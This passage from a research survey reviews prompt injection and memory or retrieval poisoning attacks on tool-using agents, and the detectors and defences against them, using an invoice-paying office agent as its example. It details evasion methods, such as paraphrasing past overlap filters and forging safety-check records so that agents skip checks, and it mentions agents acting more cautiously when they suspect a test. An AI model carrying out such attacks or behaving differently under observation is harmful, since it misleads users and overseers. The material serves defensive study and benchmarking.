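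Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave an agent running on GPT-4o mini 20 small office tasks and varied whether the injection appeared in the result of its first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool.

| Tool with the injection | Runs that reached it | Successful attacks | Success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
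| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the decline comes from agents finishing before they reached the planted text. Every task needed at most three tools, so agents seldom called a fourth or fifth. Among runs that reached the text, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 when the text was at the first tool and 2 of 7 when it was at the third, a difference that could be due to chance. In one of those two successes, the agent had called the "third" tool first.

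Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the injected instruction. When the injection was in the first tool, the model called no tools in 9 of 20 runs and ignored the instruction in the other 11.

Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result, since 67% of the successful attacks occurred there. This would poorly protect an office agent that opens sixty invoices, any of which could contain an injection. The experiment also barely tests context pressure, because each run has only three short tool results.

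### Why detectors struggle with long documents

Many detectors read only a small piece of text at a time. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) lists settings for 14 detectors, 10 of which have a window of 512 tokens. For 7 of these 10, the researchers cut off everything after the limit, so an instruction on the third page of a contract would never reach the detector.

The alternative is to split the document and flag it if any piece looks suspicious, but then false alarms add up. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean pieces and its errors are independent. For a document of about 20,000 tokens, split into 40 pieces, the chance of a false alarm is

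1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) measured this effect on emails with DeFuse, a detector that scores a document by its most suspicious short stretch. To catch every injection, it had to flag 0.2% of clean documents at 20 words and 29.6% at 2,000 words. With a fixed threshold, it flagged every clean document of 2,000 words. Even at that length, an injected document had a 99.8% chance of scoring higher than a clean one, so injections were still detectable, but the threshold needed to rise with length.

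On LongPIBench's synthetic documents, the detector DataSentinel flagged 54% to 100% of clean documents, depending on the task. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged at most 4% of them but missed 37% to 98% of injections. When Liu and colleagues split the documents into smaller segments, most detectors missed fewer injections but raised more false alarms.

Length isn't to blame for every failure. A detector based on the small language model DistilBERT flagged every clean document in LongPIBench. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a study of legal contracts, a DistilBERT detector already reached its maximum flag rate on fragments of 16 to 24 tokens. Splitting documents can't fix a detector like that. Training matters too: detectors trained on injections at only one position did much worse when the injection was elsewhere, according to *Can Indirect Prompt Injection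 Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*

### Removing suspect text

Two methods skip the question of whether a document contains an attack. MINE keeps the text most relevant to the user's question and drops the rest. It divides the context into spans of at least 50 characters, embeds the spans and the question, and gives each span a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then adjusts the weights over 20 steps to maximise

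−½ log(1 − c²) − 0.4 V

Here c is the cosine similarity between the question and the weighted average of the spans, and V measures how far the spans spread around that average. With natural logarithms, the first term is 0.51 when c is 0.8 but 0.05 when c is 0.3, so it favours spans about the question. The second term penalises spans unlike the others. An order to write a shoe advertisement scores badly on both. The model then receives the 5 highest-weighted spans from a short context or 40 from a long one.

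MINE barely reduces accuracy when there is no attack. On short clean contexts, Llama 3.1 70B answered 92.2% of questions correctly with it and 92.5% without it. On long contexts, filtering and answering took 0.78 seconds per question, compared with 1.13 seconds for the repeated request and 2.06 for the trained detector.

An attacker who knows the method can write an instruction on the same subject as the question. For example, an instruction about paying the printer would be on topic inside the printer's own invoice. Phan and colleagues tested this kind of attack by planting two on-topic instructions at opposite ends of the text. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time in short contexts and 23.2% in long ones, and accuracy under attack fell from 85% to 65%. MINE keeps eight times as many spans from a long context as from a short one, which leaves more room for planted text and may explain part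 of the rise.

PISanitizer looks for text that a model would obey. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, give the document to Llama 3.1 8B with an order to do whatever the document asks, and have the model produce a single token. If the model is following an instruction in the document, that instruction's tokens should receive high attention weights. For each token k, the software averages the weights over the H attention heads in each layer l, then takes the highest layer average:

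sₖ = maxₗ (1/H) Σₕ aₖ(l, h)

It smooths these scores, groups nearby peaks and deletes the group with the highest peak if that peak exceeds 0.01. It repeats this up to five times in case there are several injections. The attacker faces a dilemma because an instruction that models readily obey should also attract the attention used to detect it.

Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six sets of tasks with contexts of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. On average, it removed 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it removed were injected. No attack, including six designed to evade the method, succeeded more than 4% of the time. PISanitizer took about 1.8 seconds per context and removed an average of 0.81 tokens from clean contexts. Its threshold is fixed at 0.01, but attention weights tend to shrink as text gets longer, so it might miss more injected tokens in contexts far longer than these.

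PISanitizer also can't distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. In AgentDojo, with an agent running on GPT-4o, it cut attack success from 48% to 3%, but when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 82% to 71%. Of the 13 tasks affected, 11 depended on an instruction in the text, such as a request to pay a bill by transfer to a given account. An office agent that pays invoices would receive such requests regularly. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that PISanitizer would not remove a false account number with no instruction attached.

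Marking retrieved text instead of deleting it can also reduce accuracy more as contexts grow. In *Semantic Overlays* (2026), marking every retrieved passage lowered accuracy on clean questions by 8.0 points at 16,000 tokens and 8.5 at 32,000, with no significant change at 2,000 or 8,000.

### Measured and inferred interactions

Most controlled comparisons of how context length affects injection use models that read one document and answer. Lee and colleagues' comparison is the exception, but it adds only 8,000 tokens and tests no defence. The claim that an agent processing invoices is easier to hijack at the sixtieth than at the first is therefore an inference, because none of these studies compares the same instruction planted early and late in a session of 100,000 tokens or more.

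The inference is reasonable for a newly opened invoice, because the hidden instruction arrives at the end of the context, where injections tend to succeed, while the rule against obeying it may be tens of thousands of tokens earlier. If the agent read the instruction fifty invoices ago, a long context could just as easily make the attack less likely to succeed.

Chen's experiments and those of Dash and colleagues combined compaction with an attack, but they don't show whether an injected command generally survives a summary more often than the user's own rule does. To find out, researchers would have to put both in the same history and track them through the same compaction.

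## How tests stage these failures

To find out whether the office agent is easier to mislead at its sixtieth invoice than at its first, a tester has to run both cases with and without an attack. What the results mean depends on choices the tester must make before the first run: what the attacker can do, what else is in the store and the context, how long the agent may work, and what counts as a failure.

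### Setting up the test

Suppose a test is meant to model an outsider who can upload one file to the company's store. If the tester edits the genuine supplier page instead, the test measures what an insider could do, because no accurate page remains to contradict the false one. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a similar choice in AgentDojo, a widely used test of injection attacks on agents. In one AgentDojo task, the agent visits a colleague's website to find her email address. The attack is in the page's main text, which an outsider couldn't normally edit. On AgentDyn's web pages, the attacker controls only an advertising banner.

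The number of planted documents matters relative to the number the retriever returns. If a test plants five false pages and the retriever returns only five pages (k = 5), the agent may see no genuine evidence, so the test can't show whether it would have preferred a genuine page to a false one.

A test also needs a clean twin, a copy of the environment without the attack. Ideally, the twin has a harmless page of similar length in place of the false one. Without a twin, the agent's ordinary mistakes count as successes for the attacker. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with attacks meant to make a system refuse any question containing a trigger. The trigger words alone often made the system answer "I don't know", even with no planted document. The study therefore excluded questions to which the clean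 system already gave the attacker's answer.

The tester must also reset the environment between runs, or a note saved in a poisoned run could mislead the agent in a later clean run. *SecPO* (2026), a study of training against injection, uses a fresh environment for every candidate attack and runs the clean tasks separately.

To test long sessions, the tester must choose what fills the context. Random text mostly tests the effect of length. Other suppliers' invoices add distractors, and having the agent make fifty-nine real payments also adds steps and the agent's own earlier mistakes. Real work is the most realistic padding, but it makes it harder to tell which of these factors caused a failure. If the padding triggers compaction in some runs, the test also partly measures the effect of what the summary left out.

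A limit on tool calls can also decide the result. An agent with only three calls may have none left to look up the supplier register, so the test measures the limit more than the agent's judgment. With a very high limit, some agents search until they run out of calls, as GPT-5 mini often did in DeepStress. A run that ends without a payment is neither a success for the attacker nor a completed task, so the tester should count it separately.

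### Four arms for one invoice

In the following test, the agent always receives the same invoice from the printing firm, either as the first task of a session (short) or as the sixtieth (long). The store contains either one false supplier page (poisoned) or a harmless page of similar length (clean). Each of the four combinations, or arms, has 400 runs. The rates are invented.

| Payments to a wrong account | Short | Long | Effect of load |
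|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 (2%) | 32 (8%) | +6 points |
| Poisoned | 120 (30%) | 200 (50%) | +20 points |
| Effect of attack | +28 points | +42 points | |

The outcome measured is a payment to any wrong account. Counting only payments to the attacker's account would be a poor way to compare the arms, because that account number doesn't appear in the clean ones.

The interaction is the difference between the attack's effect in long sessions and its effect in short ones:

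(50 − 8) − (30 − 2) = 14 points

A tester who runs all four arms can attribute 28 points of the 48-point rise to the attack alone, 6 to load alone and 14 to their interaction. With only the clean short arm and the poisoned long arm, the tester would see the same rise but might blame all of it on the attack.

Whether load strengthens the attack depends on whether its effect is measured in odds or percentage points. In short sessions, the attack raises the rate of wrong payments from 2% to 30%, an increase of 28 points that multiplies the odds by 21. In long sessions, it raises the rate from 8% to 50%, an increase of 42 points that multiplies the odds by only 11.5. The difference in points is more useful to the company because it loses money on each wrong payment.

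The interaction also takes more runs to measure than a simple comparison, because it combines the random error of four rates. With n runs per arm, its standard error is

√( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n )

With 400 runs per arm, the 95% interval for the interaction is about 14 ± 7 points. Using only 100 runs per arm would widen it to about 14 ± 15, which includes zero.

### Forced exposure and real retrieval

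A false page can mislead the agent only if the agent sees it. Some tests guarantee this by putting the page into the context, while others show the page only if the retriever returns it. Suppose that 180 of the 200 wrong payments in the poisoned long arm went to the attacker's account, and the tester recorded how each of those runs came to pay it.

| Stage | Runs | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
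| All runs | 400 | – |
| The retriever returns the false page | 300 | 75% |
| The agent enters the false number in the payment form | 240 | 80% |
| The payment goes out | 180 | 75% |

The end-to-end success rate is 180 out of 400, or 45%. A test with forced exposure skips the first stage and would give about 60%, assuming the agent treats a pasted page like a retrieved one. That assumption can fail, as it did for GPT-5.1 in the study by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues. Reporting only the 80% would make the attack look nearly twice as successful as it was.

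Forced exposure is still useful for studying what an agent believes. If the retriever returned the false page in only 5% of runs, 400 runs would produce about 20 exposures, too few to learn much from. But forced exposure only tests what the agent does with such a page. It doesn't measure how often an attacker would get one in front of the agent.

HAE-GEO's fooled rate covers only exposed runs, so comparing it between arms can mislead when their sessions differ in length. An agent deep in a long session may word its searches differently and find the false page less often, or find it mainly on harder invoices, so the exposed runs in the two arms aren't alike. The rate over all runs is the fairer comparison, and the stage rates help explain it.

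*AgentDojo* pairs each user task with a sequence of tool calls that solves it and places injections in the data those calls retrieve. An agent that makes different calls may not encounter the injections.

### Checks on actions and model judges

AgentDojo uses software to check every task by comparing the state of the environment before and after the run. For a payment, the software can read the recipient's account number in the simulated bank. AgentDojo avoids model judges because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over a judge that reads the same text.

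A strict check can miss partial damage. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which also uses AgentDojo, counts an attack as successful only if the agent reaches the attacker's goal with the required details. If the agent sent the attacker the wrong amount of money, the attack could therefore count as a failure, even though the company would still have lost that money.

Judges are hard to avoid when the outcome is text, such as a product recommendation, and their criteria can greatly change the result. In Ahad and colleagues' experiments on false policies, for example, the judge reported far more violations than a text search did.

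Testers can compare a judge's labels with human labels, but agreement on ordinary cases doesn't show that the judge would resist an injection. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5-mini correctly classified the cause of memory failures in 98.4% of the cases they checked by hand, but none of those cases involved an attacker.

### No failures in 27 runs

In Chen's experiments on compaction, no model broke a rule that was still in its full history. Each model had 27 such runs. If a model's true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate:

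p = 1 − 0.05^(1/27) = 0.105

The true rate could be as high as about 10.5%. A tester needs 299 runs without a failure to bring this upper bound below 1%.

Even 10.5% may be too low, because the 27 runs were three repeats of nine tasks. If the repeats of a task always turned out the same way, there would be only nine independent results, and the bound would rise to 28%. Pooling all seven models gives 189 runs and a bound of 1.6%, but this applies to their average, and one model could be much worse.

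The same caution applies to AgentDojo's 629 security cases, which pair 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals. Resisting one goal in twenty tasks is weaker evidence than resisting twenty different goals.

### Thirteen poisoning attacks and a fuller store

Zhang and colleagues built RAG Security Bench to compare 13 poisoning attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions. The main tests use GPT-4o-mini with k set to 5, and 100 target questions for each type of attack. The benchmark includes five standard question sets and two expanded versions of each. The expanded versions keep the same questions but add either 5 or 30 generated passages per question to the store, all supporting the correct answer. The table gives results for some of the attacks on Natural Questions.

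| Attack success (%) | Original store | 5 correct passages added | 30 correct passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62 | 11 | 3 |
| CorruptRAG, stronger version | 88 | 50 | 20 |
| Passage with a direct command | 94 | 16 | 8 |
| Blocker document written by a model | 87 | 5 | 4 |
| AgentPoison, adapted to cause refusals | 99 | 5 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a store rich in relevant material offers some passive protection. The test makes this protection look stronger than it would usually be, because each added passage begins with the target question, the technique PoisonedRAG uses to get its passages retrieved. Few company archives contain thirty pages that give a printer's account number and open with the employee's exact request. The result does show that honest and false documents can crowd each other out in the same way.

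The benchmark also scores retrieval separately with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of retrieved passages that are planted with the share of planted passages that are retrieved. With 5 correct passages added, PoisonedRAG's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.48, which accounts for much of the attack's decline. CorruptRAG had a slightly lower F1, 0.40, but succeeded more than four times as often, so its passages were evidently more persuasive once the model read them.

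The separate score also helps explain why PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time here but 97% in the original study. Retrieval was nearly perfect, so the difference must arise afterwards. The researchers attribute it to the model, which changed because Google has withdrawn the PaLM 2 model used in the original study.

On Natural Questions, two simple filters had almost no effect on most attacks, while TrustRAG, which combines filtering with other changes, reduced all 13 to 6% or less. These were published attacks, and an attacker who knew about TrustRAG could try to adapt them.

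### AgentDojo and its successors

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. In the bank, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill saved as a file, while an injection in the data tries to get money sent to the attacker. The benchmark reports three rates:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
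- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success is the share of security cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

AgentDojo has since grown to over 900 pairs of tasks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Testers can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check whether the agent can achieve it. Otherwise, an agent may seem secure just because it can't carry out the attack. In the benchmark's first tests, in 2024, weaker models often tried to follow the injected instructions but failed to complete them.

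Models vary widely in their resistance to the standard attack, a fixed text that presents the attacker's goal as an important message. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that without any defence, the attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases and against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 36% to 83%, depending on the kind of task. The Claude agent already resists the attack so often that any defence added to it will seem nearly perfect in this test. Ma, Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained many newer models on this attack's template, so they based their main comparison on older models.

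An agent's caution can also look like resistance to injection. In *Render Before Reading*, Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under the default prompt, but it often put off financial tasks that the user had described vaguely. The researchers then told it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. Li and colleagues added a similar instruction to AgentDyn because agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation. These changes make it easier to see whether an agent obeys an injection, but the results may overstate the risk for an office agent that can ask for clarification or confirmation.

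AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 560 security cases. Its tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and all of them require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. Li and colleagues count 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. AgentDyn's web pages and emails also contain helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying, so a defence can't score well by discarding every instruction.

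With no defence, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 53% of AgentDyn's tasks, and attacks succeeded in 38% of cases. CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's plan in advance, reduced both figures to zero. Ranking defences by attack success rate alone would put CaMeL first, even though the agent completed no tasks with it.

AgentDyn uses the same fixed attack as AgentDojo by default, and a defence can learn to block one attack text without recognising others. AutoDojo therefore rewrites the attack for each agent and defence, using only feedback on whether earlier attempts succeeded. PIGuard completely blocked the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten attacks.

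The average attack success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much each request leaves to outside content. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action open, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. For the two more specific kinds of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. "Pay this invoice" falls between the extremes, because the user names the action but leaves the amount and the account to the document. A benchmark of mostly fully specified requests would understate the risk to an agent that pays invoices.

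### Telling ordinary failures from attacks

If the office agent pays the wrong account, the cause could be a planted note, an outdated one or a good note that it never retrieved. MemFail locates ordinary failures of this kind in four systems that give agents a long-term memory. It first stores facts through a series of conversations and later asks questions that depend on them. After a failure, the judge sees the whole store and the retrieved memories, and goes through four checks in order:

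1. If the store has no trace of the fact, storage failed.
2. If a trace exists but an important detail is missing, the summary failed.
3. If the memory is intact but the system didn't return it, retrieval failed.
4. If the agent had the memory and still answered wrongly, its reasoning failed.

In one case, a character builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The store kept the hobby and a note about his changing motivation but lost the threshold, so the agent couldn't tell that a motivation of 5 was too low. The telephone rule could lose its condition (a changed account) in the same way. Garg and colleagues found that most failures came from summaries or retrieval, and that giving the memory systems a stronger model didn't generally help.

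In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated storage from retrieval by testing what a reader could reconstruct about 50 simulated users, first from the agent's entire store and then from the five memories its own search returned. For the memory system Mem0, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.47 out of 1, so some of the information was in the store but the search didn't return it. Task results wouldn't have shown this, because even an agent without memory completed 99.9% of the tasks.

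Neither benchmark includes an attacker, and a planted note would pass all four of MemFail's checks because the system would store it, keep its details, retrieve it and use it as designed. To detect such a note, an investigator has to ask what the agent would have done without it.

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, do this after an agent has already done harm. Despite the similar name, their method is unrelated to the benchmark just described. It removes one retrieved memory m at a time, replays the request, and calculates

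influence(m) = harm in the original run − harm in the replay without m

Harm is either 1 or 0, so a memory scores 1 if removing it prevents the harm. The method combines this score with a measure of how strongly each memory contradicts similar ones, then deletes the most suspicious entries. Tan and colleagues tested it on MINJA, which plants false examples through ordinary use. In a question-answering agent running on GPT-4o, with planted entries making up 20% of the memory, the method cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 0%. Deleting the same number of entries at random gave a success rate of 74%.

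When planted entries made up 25% of the memory, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time after the audit. If two notes give the same false account number, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to be the cause. The notes also agree with each other, which makes them look less anomalous. (The paper's results for DeepSeek are inconsistent, giving a success rate after the audit of 10% in one place and 0% in another for the same share of planted entries.)

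The test also gives the auditor an unrealistic advantage. A run counts as harmful only if the agent gives one of the attack's answer labels or buys the attacker's chosen product. A real investigator might not know to look for these outcomes. Ordinary mistakes don't count as harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can tell them from attacks. Replay identifies a cause but can't establish intent, so it would single out an outdated supplier note written in good faith just as readily as a planted one.

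Another approach is to check the log of the run for signs of the attack. *Agent-Fence*, by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, counts a wrong answer as a security failure only if the log shows that untrusted content entered the agent's memory or plans, or influenced a protected decision. Software labels the clear cases and two people review the others. On a sample of 20% of the cases, the reviewers' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The method can miss an attack that influences the agent without leaving evidence in the log.

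A log also has to separate what influenced a decision from what justified it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. None of the benchmarks catalogued in the survey evaluates the complete chain from evidence to outcome. For the office agent, a tester would need the matching run without the attack to measure how many wrong payments the attack adds, a replay to find which note led to a particular payment, and a record of who wrote that note.

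### Synthetic documents and agents that suspect a test

Most of these tests use invented material because the tester has to know which documents are false. Language models wrote all of MemFail's data and the correct passages that Zhang and colleagues added to their stores. Model-written documents tend to be tidier and more uniform than a company's files, which can bias a test in either direction. If a different model wrote the planted pages, a filter might catch them by their style but miss false pages written by a person. If the accurate pages are unusually clear, the agent may find the right answer more easily than it would among badly scanned invoices.

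An agent may also recognise that it is being tested and become more careful than it would be in real use. Crude documents can make it suspicious too, as early drafts of HAE-GEO's false pages did. In the four-arm test, crude planted pages would raise suspicion only in the poisoned arms and make the attack look weaker than it is. Artificial padding would raise suspicion only in the long arms, and the tester could mistake the extra caution for an effect of length.

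A tester can search the agent's written reasoning for remarks that the setting looks artificial and compare how often they occur in each arm of the test. Finding none is weak evidence that the agent treated the setting as real, since a model can change its behaviour without writing such a remark, and some products hide the reasoning. Copies of real invoices and supplier pages, with only the account number changed, contain fewer signs that the setting is artificial.

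## Defences at the store and in retrieval

A company can try to stop a planted note before it causes a wrong payment, rather than only trace it afterwards. It can limit who writes to the store, record where entries came from, filter them, cap the space that untrusted text can take up, or have the model weigh passages separately. Most published attacks start at the store, but only 4 of the 56 defence studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed mainly protect it, and 2 of those 4 only trace a bad answer back to its source afterwards.

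### Write permission and signatures

The office agent's company could let only the accounts team create or edit supplier pages, so that a printing firm couldn't add one by uploading a file. But it can't keep outsiders' files out of the invoice folder, because the agent's job is to read their invoices. The agent also writes to the store, and its notes can repeat anything it has read.

Write permission fails if someone gets around the software that enforces it, for example through a badly configured database. Signatures can catch entries written this way. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, has a server compute a tag for every memory the agent saves:

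tag = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ‖ time)

HMAC is a standard function that turns a text and a secret key K into a short code, called a tag, and ‖ means that the parts are joined. Before the agent uses an entry, the software recomputes the tag and discards the entry if the result doesn't match the stored tag. Changing one digit of an account number changes the tag, and nobody without the key can work out the new one.

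Sharma tested this on 15 questions about an invented company's policies, such as its spending limits. When an attacker wrote false entries straight into the database, 93% to 100% of the attacks succeeded without signatures. None succeeded with signatures, because the design keeps unsigned entries from reaching the model. Checking a signature takes less than a microsecond. The main ongoing burden is replacing the key, which Sharma advises doing every 30 to 90 days. Each replacement invalidates all earlier memories.

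A signature shows who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true. When a legitimate user planted the false entry, it carried a valid signature, and the attack still succeeded at least 93% of the time. Signing also doesn't help when an attacker gets the agent to write the entry. In another of Sharma's tests, the attacker only sent the agent ordinary queries. The agent saved and signed the false claim itself, and the claim was among the retrieved candidates in all 150 trials.

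### Recording where an entry came from

A store can also label each entry with the channel it arrived through, such as the user, a trusted tool or an outside web page. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an attacker can "launder" an untrusted origin. The agent may summarise a web page, so the note looks like the agent's own. A trusted tool may return text the attacker supplied. Or the attacker may plant several entries that seem to confirm each other.

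In Louck's design, software labels each entry by the channel it came through, never by its wording. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, so a summary of an outsider's email keeps the email's label. An untrusted entry can determine a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm the account number or the user approves that exact payment. In tests on eight models, laundering succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against this one. Louck also proved the rule sound for a small formal model of such a system, using software to check all 3,270 reachable states.

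The proof assumes that the labels are correct. If an attacker takes over a tool that the company trusts, the tool's output gets a trusted label, which is why the design calls for two confirmations. The design restricts only actions, so the agent could still give an employee a false account number, as long as it showed the source. Because untrusted labels spread, an agent that reads outside mail all day would probably end up with few notes it could act on without asking someone.

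*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes typed provenance, a scheme that records more than the channel. Each entry has a type, a list of the entries it depends on, a period of validity and a list of who may see it. An email in which the printer announces a new account is an "attributed report", which is evidence only that the sender said so. The agent's own conclusion from the email is an "interpretation". Text that the agent merely found is "unverified retrieval", and nothing that depends on it can become a report or an observed event. Before the agent makes a statement about itself or its user, a checker looks for a current entry that supports it. A period of validity would have stopped the office agent from reusing the clerk's one-off permission to skip the phone call.

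The list of dependencies also lets the software count sources properly. If R(u) is the set of original sources from which entry u derives, two entries are independent only if

R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

Three notes derived from one email share an original source, so they count as one. But the software can only use the links it has on record. If one marketer writes separate reviews for three websites, no recorded link connects them, and the software would treat them as independent unless the company's policy excludes such sites as sources.

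He and Yu tested the scheme on 24 handwritten cases. It blocked all 19 unsupported claims and allowed all 5 supported ones, while a simpler rule based on source tags let through 18 of the 19. They wrote both the rules and the cases, used claims that were already structured, and ran the test without a language model. The test therefore confirms that the program follows its rules. A working system would also have to extract claims from ordinary text and record every dependency, which is likely to be much harder.

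### What content filters miss

Many systems screen the text of an entry for signs of an attack. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested such screening in Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges stating a wrong fact, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store and lowered accuracy from 85% to 30%.

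Aegis screens each new entry in four stages, the last of which is a language model. This caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but refused none of the 360 false memories. As with MPBench's fabricated facts, the text contained no sign of an attack. (The paper's abstract pairs the 83% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless sentences that contain suspicious words. That rate belongs to a cheaper version without the language model, and the full version's rate was 3.5%.)

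Sharma offers a proof that no filter based only on content can guarantee protection. Sharma assumes that fluent text on the right subject will pass, so the proof applies to filters for style and relevance. It doesn't rule out checking the claim against a second source.

### TRIS

A filter may still catch the tricks that get a false passage retrieved. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, place three filters between the retriever and the model:

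- Clustering embeds the retrieved passages again with a different embedding model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
- The overlap check drops any passage whose first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question, as PoisonedRAG's passages do.
- The consistency check asks a language model to answer the question from memory, then drops passages that clearly contradict its answer, unless they show signs of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

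The researchers planted five PoisonedRAG passages per question and retrieved the top 50. The table gives results for Natural Questions, and its "tuned opening" column covers PoisonedRAG's white-box version.

| Filters in use | Attack success (%): repeated question | Attack success (%): tuned opening | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 74 | – |
| Clustering | 33 | 57 | 0.01 s |
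| Overlap | 4 | 71 | 0.01 s |
| Consistency | 68 | 71 | 2.9 s |
| Clustering and overlap | 3 | 53 | 0.01 s |
| Clustering and consistency | 11 | 28 | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9 | 28 | 15.2 s |

The overlap check stops most attacks that repeat the question, but it hardly affects a tuned opening. All three filters together did worse against the simple attack than clustering and overlap alone, because the consistency check sometimes removed genuine passages. By default, TRIS therefore runs that check only when the other two disagree. With this default, attack success fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Accuracy returned to within 2 points of its normal level on Natural Questions and 6 on MS MARCO. It stayed 16 points below normal on HotpotQA, where many questions need more than one passage.

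An attacker who knows about the overlap check can evade it by paraphrasing the question. Almost all the paraphrased passages still reached the top 50, and the check removed practically none of them. The attack succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions. Running the consistency check on every question lowered the success rate to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Bin Munir and colleagues have not tested attackers who also know the clustering model or the exact thresholds.

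TRIS would suit the office agent poorly for two reasons. First, when the retriever returned only 5 passages instead of 50, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time despite the filters. The researchers attribute this to unreliable clustering with so few passages, but five planted passages can also fill all five places and leave no genuine text to keep. Second, the consistency check works only if the model learned the answer in training. It removed nothing on ten questions about events after the model's training data ended, and it would have no basis for checking a printer's account number either.

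### FARMA and SENTINEL

An attacker can also forge records of the agent's own work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this attack called FARMA, which plants records claiming that the agent has already completed a safety check, such as confirming the printer's new account by phone. The records contain no instruction to skip anything, so a keyword filter doesn't flag them. The attacker then adds ten more records, each citing the earlier ones as precedent. Because the forged records are now the majority, they defeat A-MemGuard, a defence that compares stored entries and rejects outliers.

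The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with an empty memory and unsafely after the attack. An agent that imports patient records skipped its checks in all 50 trials on each of three models, whether it had no defence, a keyword filter or A-MemGuard. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 52% of the time on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent, both of which could see competing evidence when making decisions.

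Karamchandani and colleagues' proposed answer, SENTINEL, has five layers, but only the Reasoning Guard mattered against FARMA. Without it the attack succeeded every time, and with it alone the attack never did. The Guard scores each entry on five signs of forgery:

F = 0.2 (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

Each s lies between 0 and 1, and the Guard rejects an entry if F exceeds 0.5. The signs are an origin that doesn't fit the content, a claim of more past runs than the store contains, many phrases typical of forged logs, an implausibly perfect record, and a stock opening. SENTINEL cut FARMA's success rate to 0% on the patient-record and shopping agents and to 6% on the question-answering agent. It rejected none of 326 genuine records and took less than a millisecond per entry.

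These results overstate how well the Guard works, because the researchers wrote its phrase list by studying FARMA's templates. By their account, one of FARMA's initial records shows three of the five signs, so it scores at most 0.6. Rewording the record to remove any one sign would lower its score to 0.4 or less, and the Guard would accept it. In a preliminary test, the Guard gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and paraphrased the records.

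FARMA also assumes that the attacker can write to the store and mark entries as the agent's own verified work. Signing entries would stop an outsider from doing this, but not an attacker who persuades the agent to write them.

### Limiting the space for untrusted text

Instead of accepting or rejecting entries, a system can rank trusted ones higher. Aegis does this by adding weighted scores, two of which matter here:

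score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

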